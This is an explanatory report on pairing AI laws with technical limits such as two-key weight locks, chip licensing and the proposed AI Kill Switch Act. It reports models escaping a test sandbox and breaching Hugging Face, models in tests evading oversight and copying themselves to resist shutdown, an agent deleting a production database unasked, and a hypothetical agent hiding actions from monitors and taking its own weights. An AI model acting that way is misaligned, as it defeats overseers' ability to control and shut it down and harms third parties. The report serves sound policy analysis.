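# Technical limits on what one actor can do with an AI system, and the laws they are paired with

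## Legal controls, technical limits and the problem of one actor acting alone

AI governance covers the laws, institutions and practices that societies use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is legal controls, which are rules backed by courts or officials, such as testing requirements, licences, audits, fines and orders to stop. A newer part is technical limits, which some writers call architectural constraints. These are features of hardware, software or system design that block or slow an act whatever the actor intends. Pairing the two means that a law requires or protects a technical limit, and the limit helps enforce the law. Such pairings usually target unilateral acts, which a single party can carry out without anyone else's consent.

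Building a large AI model takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips, measured in operations (FLOP). In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Training produces the model weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, which takes far less compute than training it.

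### A company head and a model without safeguards

Suppose the head of an AI company wants to run its strongest model with no training to refuse dangerous requests, no output filter and nobody reading the logs. Transformer's July 2026 article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that researchers inside AI companies often test "helpful-only" models, which lack the guardrails of the public versions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the research group Apollo Research, says individuals in a company may have "privileged access" to such internal systems. The head may only want to speed up research, but Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could seize power with AI, treats senior executives as the most significant threat to a company's safeguards, because they may already hold the necessary permissions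 or can demand them.

Suppose a statute forbids anyone to run a model of that strength without safeguards unless a regulator has agreed. The head can still type the command, and the model runs that evening. The statute relies on people expecting a fine or prosecution, and on others nearby, such as an engineer who won't help to break the law or a colleague who reports it. All of this depends on somebody finding out while a court can still do something about it. For most offences that is good enough. Sastry and colleagues observe that policymakers have often preferred to impose costs after a harm, and they make an exception for harms so large that no offender could pay for them.

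A two-party lock acts earlier than legal controls. The company keeps the weights encrypted, and the server that decrypts them needs approval from two named people. The head of the company can't decrypt them alone, and the lock works without anyone having to detect an offence or prove intent. But it only checks for two approvals, so the second person has to judge whether the reason for a request is good, and the head probably hired that person and can probably dismiss them. The head can also tell the engineers to rebuild the server without the lock. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections it recommends, although it expects removal to become harder as companies add protections, justify them well and make them easy to live with.

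### Signatures, shared approval and attestation

The approvals in such a lock are usually digital signatures. A signer holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key to produce a signature for a particular message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature was made with that private key for exactly that message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A signature proves only that someone used the key, and that person may be a thief or an employee under pressure from a boss.

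With k-of-n approval, the machine goes ahead only after verifying signatures from at least k of n named parties. A company might name five officers and require any three. In the simplest version, two-party authorization, one person makes a request and another must approve it. Engineers can also split a decryption key into n pieces so that any k of them rebuild it, and no complete key exists until k people cooperate. Sastry and colleagues describe a stricter version for training runs, in which the chips would start work only after every party had signed the job, much as some locks on nuclear weapons need more than one authorized person. In any of these schemes, a key-holder is a party whose approval the system needs to start, continue or stop.

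Attestation uses signatures to verify the software a machine loads. The manufacturer puts a private key inside a chip. When the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software it is loading and signs it. The fingerprint is a hash, a short number that changes if any part of the software changes. A remote regulator or customer can then compare it with the fingerprint of the approved software. Forethought proposes a simpler use of fingerprints, which is to take one of a model's weights immediately after training, store it in several safe places, and check later that nobody has altered the model.

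### Architecture as a regulator

In *The New Chicago School* (1998), the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig gave an influential account of why a statute and a lock work so differently. He applied it to the internet in *The Law of the Horse* (1999). Lessig identifies four regulators of behaviour. Law regulates through the threat of punishment after the act. Social norms work the same way, except that a community does the punishing. Markets regulate by price. Architecture is the physical world as people find it, including what others have built. Unlike law, it constrains people at the moment they act, since "one doesn't walk through a brick wall only to be punished later on". On a network, the architecture is the code, which makes some acts possible and others impossible.

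All four constrain the company head, but unequally. Price is a serious barrier to outsiders. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million in rented compute. Price hardly constrains a head whose company has already paid for the model. Norms, including a company's own written policy, last as long as the company wants them to. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capability far outstripped safety research. It needed neither a court's permission nor a second keyholder's approval to do so. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

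Law can also work by changing the other three regulators. In Lessig's smoking example, a government can ban cigarettes, tax them, pay for advertisements against them, or make manufacturers reduce the nicotine. The nicotine rule affects even smokers who have never heard of it, because it changes the cigarette. A rule that AI companies must keep their weights behind two keys works the same way.

The simplest pairing is a law that requires a technical limit. Lessig sketched an example for the web, a statute that would make browser companies include a "kids mode" in which the browser told websites that the user was a minor. The sites would then have to block harmful material. He thought it practical partly because two companies made about 90% of browsers and could hardly hide from a regulator. Advanced AI chips also come from very few firms, which is one reason proposals for legally required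 limits often start with chips.

Laws can also forbid tampering with technical limits. The people best placed to remove a limit are often those who installed it, so without such a law they may remove it once it becomes inconvenient. Sastry and colleagues describe several limits on AI chips but call them highly speculative and unproven, and say that such limits cannot work on their own. They want ordinary enforcement as well, including ways to verify that a mechanism is still intact.

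Someone has to control access to AI systems and the compute used to train them, and law can settle who. For risky training runs, Sastry and colleagues suggest regulators, independent auditors or an international body. They would prefer not to leave access decisions to the cloud companies that rent out compute, because those companies profit from granting access. In June 2026, with no statute settling who should decide, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, officials were to approve access customer by customer, under a nominally voluntary review. OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials when the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, phoned to warn against going ahead without sign-off from more agencies. The government had become a second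 approver, but the company could not be sure which officials' approval would be enough.

In the remaining form of pairing, the technical limit produces evidence for enforcing the law. A chip that attests to its software lets an inspector check what it is running, and a two-key server can record who approved what. In Lessig's browser scheme, the signal that protected children could also have exposed violations. An FBI program could visit websites with kids mode switched on and list those that broke the law by letting it in.

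### Where a limit sits and whom it stops

A designer can put a limit at several points between the chip and the finished act, and the choice largely decides whom it stops.

| Point of control | Example of a limit | Whom it can stop | Who may get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The chip works only with a current signed licence | Whoever holds the chip, including a thief or a foreign state | Users of chips without the feature; whoever signs the licences |
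| Data centre | A cloud company caps a customer's compute until an audit is complete | Customers who rent compute | Developers with their own data centres; the cloud company |
| Weights | Two people must approve decryption | One insider; a thief with one stolen account | Two insiders who collude; an owner who can rebuild the system; anyone with a leaked copy |
| Deployment | Filters and monitoring surround the model | Outside users and most staff | Staff with a helpful-only version; anyone with the weights |
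| Single action | A payment waits for approval | An AI agent | Whoever configures the check; an agent that finds another route |

The chip row describes a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature of an AI chip that reports or restricts how people use it. Because the mechanism is part of the chip, it works even in places where a court order would not. It does little to control small models or models that already exist. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment on Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published. With $200 and a single chip, researchers trained away the model's safety features, after which it answered most requests for harmful information. Neither a limit on large training runs nor a filter on someone else's service would have prevented this.

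An execution gate is a check outside the AI model that an agent's action must pass before it takes effect. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or sending money, as well as producing text. Limits on agents have become urgent for AI companies themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that guardrail-free versions of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into a database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, describes the new controls: sandboxes that restrict a model's privileges, virtual machines around those sandboxes, and network perimeters that cut the whole training cluster off from the internet. These controls all act on the model. For the separate problem of an executive with authority over the cluster's configuration, the post points to an internal Safety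 Advisory Group, which may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees them.

A similar problem arises when a state holds the key, because a government veto over deployment restrains the company but not the government. Forethought counts heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. For military AI, it therefore suggests sending orders through several officials or requiring approval from several senior ones, possibly with a judge able to veto.

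### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that much of the problem of a company head acting alone remains even when that person has good intentions. They imagine several agents, each able to take a step that affects everyone, and each wanting to take it only if it serves the common good. Each agent's estimate of the step's value equals the true value plus a random error, and each agent acts if its estimate is positive.

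Say the step is in fact harmful, and each of n agents has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that nobody makes the mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that somebody acts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If ten companies each judge the question correctly 95% of the time (p = 0.05), the chance that at least one of them commits the harmful act is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty companies it is 92%. The outcome depends on the most optimistic company, which is also the one most likely to be wrong. Publishing a model's weights fits this pattern well, because one release is enough and nobody can recall the copies.

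That formula assumes that the companies err independently. If all ten rely on the same flawed test, they will err together, and the chance falls back to 5%. Real companies presumably lie somewhere in between. The formula also assumes that nobody learns from the others' restraint. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that rational agents would raise their bar for acting as the group grows, but they doubt that people can make this calculation in practice. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, offers an easier remedy, which is to defer to laws or customs that assign the decision to somebody. A lock that needs several keys achieves a similar result even when people would not defer.

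Vetoes produce the opposite error. When all ten key-holders must agree, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a good act harmful, the group blocks the good act 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and give the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council as an example. Requiring any two of the ten to approve is a compromise between requiring one and requiring all. If approvers erred independently, it would cut the risk of the harmful act to about 9%, from 40% when one approval is enough.

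The importance of the curse is open to dispute. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, defends people who act without society's consent and points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their principle. That seems a fair objection to a general rule of conformity. It is a weaker objection to requiring shared approval for the few acts that nobody can undo, where a lone actor's mistake does far more harm than a delay.

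People who want to control such acts largely disagree about how to do it. Some want the law to set duties and leave the engineering to developers. Others want governments to be able to order a shutdown, or want limits built into the chips. Those who worry most about insiders and officials would split control within companies and governments, while those who worry about AI agents would require authorization before an agent acts. Opponents of built-in limits say they can invade privacy, create new security holes and concentrate power in whoever controls them.

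## The case for legal duties that leave the engineering to the developer

A law can hold an AI company responsible for harm and still let its engineers decide how to prevent it. People who favour this approach oppose statutes that prescribe a particular lock, chip feature or shutdown switch. They disagree about how much new law AI needs. Some think product liability and competition are nearly enough, while others want companies to publish safety plans, report incidents and open their records to auditors.

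### Liability and competition

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, has argued that market forces can manage the risks of AI (Ingham, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*). According to RBC-Ukraine's *Закони не потрібні* ("Laws are not needed"), he argues that safety is an engineering problem, that companies gain nothing from unsafe products because the market will punish them, and that existing product-liability law already covers the risks. He thinks a company that doubts its product should hold it back. He has also said that AI labs unable to control their systems should shut down (TechSpot, 2026, *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut*).

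Huang does accept some regulation. Goldman Sachs' *Nvidia CEO Huang urges faster AI development to make it safer* records that in 2023 he expected each industry's existing regulator to handle AI, with the highway safety agency judging AI in cars and the aviation agency judging AI in planes. He rejected a single regulatory system for all AI because he thought nobody could know enough to run it.

A company that is liable for the harm it causes has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and officials don't need to know which precaution that is. Courts can also apply existing law to new products. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* recounts a wrongful-death suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had heavily used Character.ai's role-playing chatbot and died by suicide. Google and Character.ai agreed to settle the suit in January 2026.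 Such a settlement may push other companies to change their designs, but this one came after the boy's death.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, warns that a government standard can become "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies meet and never exceed, "as opposed to competing on safety". He made this argument against the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill on government shutdown orders, in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. The article gives the example of commercial drones, where it blames years of American approvals and paperwork for China's lead, and Thierer complains that delivering blood by drone to a remote village is illegal in America.

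Thierer's warning applies only if companies would otherwise have done more than the minimum, which requires customers who can tell a safe developer from a careless one. Customers may notice when a chatbot gives dangerous answers, but they can't see how a company guards its model weights or who runs its unreleased models, so competition gives the company little reason to be careful about either.

Each side also suspects the other's motives. Critics quoted by RBC-Ukraine say Nvidia profits from avoiding anything that slows chip sales. Huang says some companies want regulations "to their advantage". Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) notes that critics make a similar charge against Anthropic and OpenAI, whose safety campaigns could entrench their market position. Even if both suspicions are correct, they don't show whether a given duty would work.

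### Disclosure, audits and incident reports

The main American bill of the disclosure camp is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Obernolte argues in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that it would protect Americans from catastrophe while giving developers clear rules. Representative Erin Houchin, another supporter, cited the escape of OpenAI's models that month, calling it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo thinks this part of the debate could move quickly because disclosure and outside audits appeal to both large developers and safety advocates.

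People who want this much oversight might still leave the design to the company, partly because designs become outdated faster than statutes can be revised. If a 2025 law had required companies to test dangerous models in an isolated environment, OpenAI would have complied, and its models would have escaped anyway. OpenAI has since added virtual machines and network perimeters, which that law would not have mentioned. But this argument works best against detailed specifications. A statute could require that no one person be able to decrypt the weights, and leave the choice of hardware and software to regulations that officials can revise.

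Developers surely know the details of their own systems best, which is another reason to leave the engineering to them. However, OpenAI chose the test environment that failed, and its knowledge did not prevent the escape. An outsider without access to the company's records would have had even less chance of spotting the weakness, so supporters of disclosure propose giving outsiders that access.

The worry about a false baseline also applies to some extent to a mandated device. An inspector can confirm that a company has installed a two-key server without learning whether the second key-holder ever refuses. But audits can fail in much the same way, because an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own safety plan will pass a company with a weak plan.

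Under the FRONTIER Act, an annual audit would therefore check compliance, and for the biggest developers a licensed independent verification organisation would also judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines "good enough" as mitigation that makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves the verifier a lot of discretion. According to the office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, the preceding June draft would have made such verifiers immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, removing one reason to audit strictly.

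### What the laws and the White House Accord require

California's SB 53 set the pattern for American law. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act has similar duties, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and presumes that those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose "systemic risk". Its fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

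| Law or agreement | Main duties | What could stop one actor before the act |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework; reports of critical incidents, normally within 15 days; whistleblower protection | A colleague who reports the plan in time |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Nothing direct |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | An audit that happens to find the weakness first |
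| EU AI Act | Model evaluation, risk reduction, cybersecurity and incident reports | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model, but mainly once it is on the market |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Framework, annual audit, incident reports, outside verification for the biggest developers | An emergency order, if officials learn of the danger in time |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Whatever controls the company chooses to install |

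None of them prescribes a lock that would keep the head of a company from running a model alone, but they could make one binding indirectly. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a company commits in its framework to having two people approve any use of a model without safeguards, breaking that commitment breaks the law. However, the company can rewrite its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change and the justification within 30 days, so a reversal like Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge would have to be public but would still be lawful.

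The FRONTIER Act as introduced has three tiers. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish transparency reports and report critical incidents. Developers with gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, measured over 36 months, must also meet the framework and annual audit requirements. Outside verification begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on an online forum, estimates that roughly five companies fall in this tier. According to the same analysis, the bill closes a gap in the June draft, which had exempted a lab with plenty of capital and no revenue.

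The bill goes beyond disclosure in one provision, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or even use inside the company if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. This is the only provision in the table that lets an official forbid a purely internal act before it happens, though it still relies on people to obey.

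The bill has changed since July, but the new text has not been published. As introduced, it would bar states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date" but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements are ready. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of changes that would preserve state laws that are stricter than the federal one, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The changes would also expand incident reporting and require audits where AI systems help build their successors. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that Obernolte had not signed on to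 them.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment and to ensure that the models don't break into other systems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement names no common auditor or single testing method, so each company can choose its own. The agreement's board committee is the part most relevant to a company head acting alone, because the auditors would report directly to it. The committee's power would depend on whether the directors can overrule the person who runs the company.

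Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called the accord's controls and audits "a significant positive step" in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Huang also signed the accord, although it allows that turning these steps into law may one day make sense. The two camps therefore disagree less about audits than their rhetoric suggests, and more about whether courts should be able to enforce them.

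### When weak duties make products less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a version of which the journal *PNAS* published in 2026, use game theory to ask which firms a safety duty should fall on. An upstream developer builds a general model to safety level β₀. A downstream specialist then adapts it for a use such as medicine and can raise safety to β₁. Buyers pay more for a safer product, so it earns revenue rβ₁. The developer receives a share δ of this, and each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. The payoffs are

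developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each firm. Before either firm moves, the regulator may announce a minimum safety level for one or both, with penalties strict enough that nobody ignores it.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the two firms split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the developer builds safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each firm earns 0.1875. If the law requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49, the developer can spend nothing on safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway and can still make a small profit doing so. The developer's payoff rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to about 0.005, and the product is slightly less safe than it was without the law. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 on the specialist alone lowers safety, by up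 to a quarter.

Stronger duties increase safety instead. If the developer must raise safety to 0.5 and the specialist must then raise it to 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25, more than before. A private promise between the firms would not have been reliable, because the specialist moves last and would profit by doing less than it promised. A minimum of 1 on the specialist alone would also double safety, but would leave the specialist with no profit. Laufer and colleagues then added performance as a second quality and solved 49,686 versions of the game numerically. Safety again fell when the minimum applied mostly to the specialist and was slightly below what the firms would have chosen without regulation.

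This is a precise version of Thierer's false baseline, except that the firm without the duty is the one that slackens. It is more of a problem for Huang's 2023 proposal to regulate AI only through the agencies for cars, planes and medicines, because that puts the duty on the specialist alone. The FRONTIER Act puts its duties on upstream developers and leaves states free to regulate how AI is used.

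It is less clear how far the result applies to real companies. The model assumes that buyers pay for safety, that firms obey the law, and that a specialist can add safety but never remove it. The last assumption does not always hold, since researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat for $200. The model also treats each firm as a single decision-maker, so it can't represent an executive who overrides the safety staff. Firms in the model may reach the minimum level of safety however they like, so it does not compare open-ended duties with mandated devices.

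### Huge harms, fast acts and people who do not fear the penalty

Liability is a weaker deterrent when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Let p(x) be the chance of an accident that does harm H when a company spends x on precautions. A company that must pay in full will choose x to minimise x + p(x)H, which is also the total cost to society. If it can pay at most A, it will minimise x + p(x)A. Suppose the harm is $500 billion and the company is worth $50 billion. A precaution that cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point saves society $5 billion on average but saves the company only $500 million, so the company will not pay $1 billion for it. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but only up to the amount insurers will cover.

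Liability is still useful in many cases despite this objection. The FRONTIER Act defines an incident as catastrophic if it causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, and the largest developers could pay damages of that size. Audits and incident reports also help with larger harms, because they can expose a weakness before anyone is hurt.

Enforcement can also be too slow. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has up to 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who must then decide whether to issue an order. That may be quick enough to halt a training run that takes months and involves many staff, but it is far too slow to stop a command that someone types in the evening or an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems overnight.

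The penalty does not deter some people. The ordinary penalty in the FRONTIER Act is up to $1 million per violation per day, or about $365 million a year for one continuing violation. The companies in the Act's top tier have each spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, and the company would pay the fine no matter who gave the order. Whistleblower protection makes a colleague more likely to speak up, but only if a colleague knows what the head of the company is planning. An insider who hopes to use the model to seize power has even less to fear, because success would put that person in charge of the prosecutors.

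Legal duties are even harder to apply to officials. The FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so its emergency orders would not cover the federal government's lawful use of a model, however dangerous. The bill does require officials who want to restrict a company's model to give written reasons and to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asks for one, and it makes the order subject to review by a federal court.

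## The case for a government power to order a shutdown

An emergency order like the FRONTIER Act's can stop a model only if the company has a working way to turn it off. Supporters of shutdown laws would therefore require developers of powerful systems to maintain an off switch, and would let an official order its use.

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement for AI developers in 2024, but the bill, SB 1047, gave no official the power to order a shutdown. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down completely, including the training run and any copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense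 of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no shutdown clause.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), argues that developers are not currently required to keep a working way to intervene. It also quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, who says that in controlled tests advanced models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid shutdown. If models sometimes resist shutdown, a company can't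 assume an untested off switch will work.

The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. It covers a company if it offers such a system to outsiders through a hosted service or programming interface, and if it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The revenue test seems to exclude a model in the year of its release, because the model earned nothing the year before, though a court might read the phrase "such technology" to mean a company's AI products in general. The Secretary of Homeland Security could also fix the problem, because the bill would require the Secretary to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

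A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules. It would have to consider a graduated scale of responses:

- slowing the model, or limiting its users or computing power
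- disabling a single capability
- suspending the system
- shutting it down
- moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version

Lieu's (2026) opinion article *AI is already too powerful* sums up the bill's design as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The bill is looser, since the agency must consider the graduated scale but need not adopt it, and an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident.

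Before issuing an order, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, and unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. They also include cases where the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill calls the pursuit of an unintended goal a "loss-of-control scenario", and its examples include a model that changes its own safety restrictions or obtains its own weights without authorization.

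Only one of these triggers requires a minimum level of harm. Lieu describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April without asking first. If a covered model had done this, it could count as loss of control, although few people would shut down a widely used model over it. The proportionality requirement is the bill's safeguard against such overreactions.

The triggers also fit an AI agent much better than a company head. A company head who deliberately runs a model without safeguards is using it as its developer intends, so the Secretary would have no covered incident to act on unless the head also sabotaged an instruction to shut the model down.

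### The order, the appeal and the fines

The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where feasible and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance through audits, operating data or inspections. Preserving the weights would let the company reverse a mistaken shutdown, but would also leave it in possession of the dangerous model.

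A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order remains in effect in the meantime. If the Secretary does not decide within five days, the request is considered refused. The company may also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill has no provision for an order to expire.

Fines can reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company with the minimum $500 million in annual revenue would owe a full year's revenue in 25 days. But under the bill, a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, so a company whose switch fails in an emergency might not be fined.

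The law would ensure that a shutdown is technically possible, but it would rely on the developer to carry out every order. Anadolu Agency explains that Homeland Security would get neither the universal switch that the law's popular name suggests nor direct access to developers' servers. Proposals for chips that stop working without a current licence aim to remove this reliance on the developer.

By the start of December 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. The tracking site PolicyRisk lists ten cosponsors who joined Moran in September and October, nine of them Democrats. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November elections and the start of the new Congress in January. If Congress does not, the bill lapses and he would have to reintroduce it, although by then he will be in the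 leadership of a Democratic House.

### An example of a shutdown

Suppose hospitals use a company's AI agent to schedule staff and order medicines. On Monday, the company's engineers discover that the agent has been hiding some of its actions from the monitoring software and has obtained its own weights. They tell Homeland Security the same day. On Tuesday, the Secretary consults the other officials and orders the company to disable the agent's ability to run code. More hidden activity appears on Wednesday, and the Secretary orders a full shutdown.

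The engineers set the gateway to reject all customer requests. They stop the model on every server, save the weights and logs, and warn the hospitals, which switch to an earlier version or go back to scheduling by hand. The company confirms that it has complied, and inspectors check the server records. On Thursday the company asks the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary has not replied by the following Tuesday, the appeal counts as denied and the company can go to court.

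Much of this depends on the company calling officials promptly on Monday. The bill allows 15 days to report an incident, and officials can't order a stop until they know about it. They can subpoena documents, but they would first need a reason to look.

The switch might also fail. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), an opinion article against the bill, describes a rogue AI that changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out its controllers, a scenario it treats as science fiction. If that happened, the engineers' commands would fail, and they would need another way to stop the AI, such as cutting the power or the network connection. The bill requires the ability to stop an AI system but does not prescribe a method.

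If the agent sent its weights to a rented server on Sunday, even a perfect shutdown at the company would leave that copy running. The bill has the same weakness with models whose weights a developer has published. In a television interview, Lieu acknowledged that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, because people can take them and change whatever they want, according to his office's summary, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

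The agency must consider the danger a shutdown poses to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. The more hospitals, banks and power companies rely on one model, the more harm a full shutdown would do, and the longer a sensible official would hesitate to order it. A backup reduces that harm only if it can do the model's work while the model is off.

### Two incidents that the bill might not cover

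Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face breach and the earlier suspension of two Anthropic models, though the bill might not have applied in either case.

The breach began during an internal OpenAI evaluation, and the definition of a covered incident excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced system that OpenAI had not released. The bill covers a company only for technology it makes available to outsiders, so the unreleased model probably falls outside it as well. SB 1047 would have required an off switch for such a model before training began.

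A court could, however, decide that the testing exemption ended when the models escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and models that have entered another company's systems are no longer in one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still running.

The exemption is sensible because testers deliberately provoke models into hiding their actions or resisting shutdown, and companies would do less of this testing if every successful provocation became a federal incident. Congress could keep the exemption for conduct that stays inside the test and remove it for conduct that affects outsiders. It would also have to extend the bill to unreleased models. Even with these changes, officials would have needed to know which company to order to shut down its system. Hugging Face announced an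 attack by an autonomous agent, which then turned out to be running on OpenAI's models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The other incident began on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

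Commerce used export law, which normally governs the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, the letter in this case cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had previously enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

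Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the legal basis plausible but incomplete. A model's weights fit the export rules best, and showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States already counts as exporting it. But customers receive answers to their prompts, not the weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. The House had passed a bill in January to close that gap for controlled technology. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether an AI provider's reply is an export.

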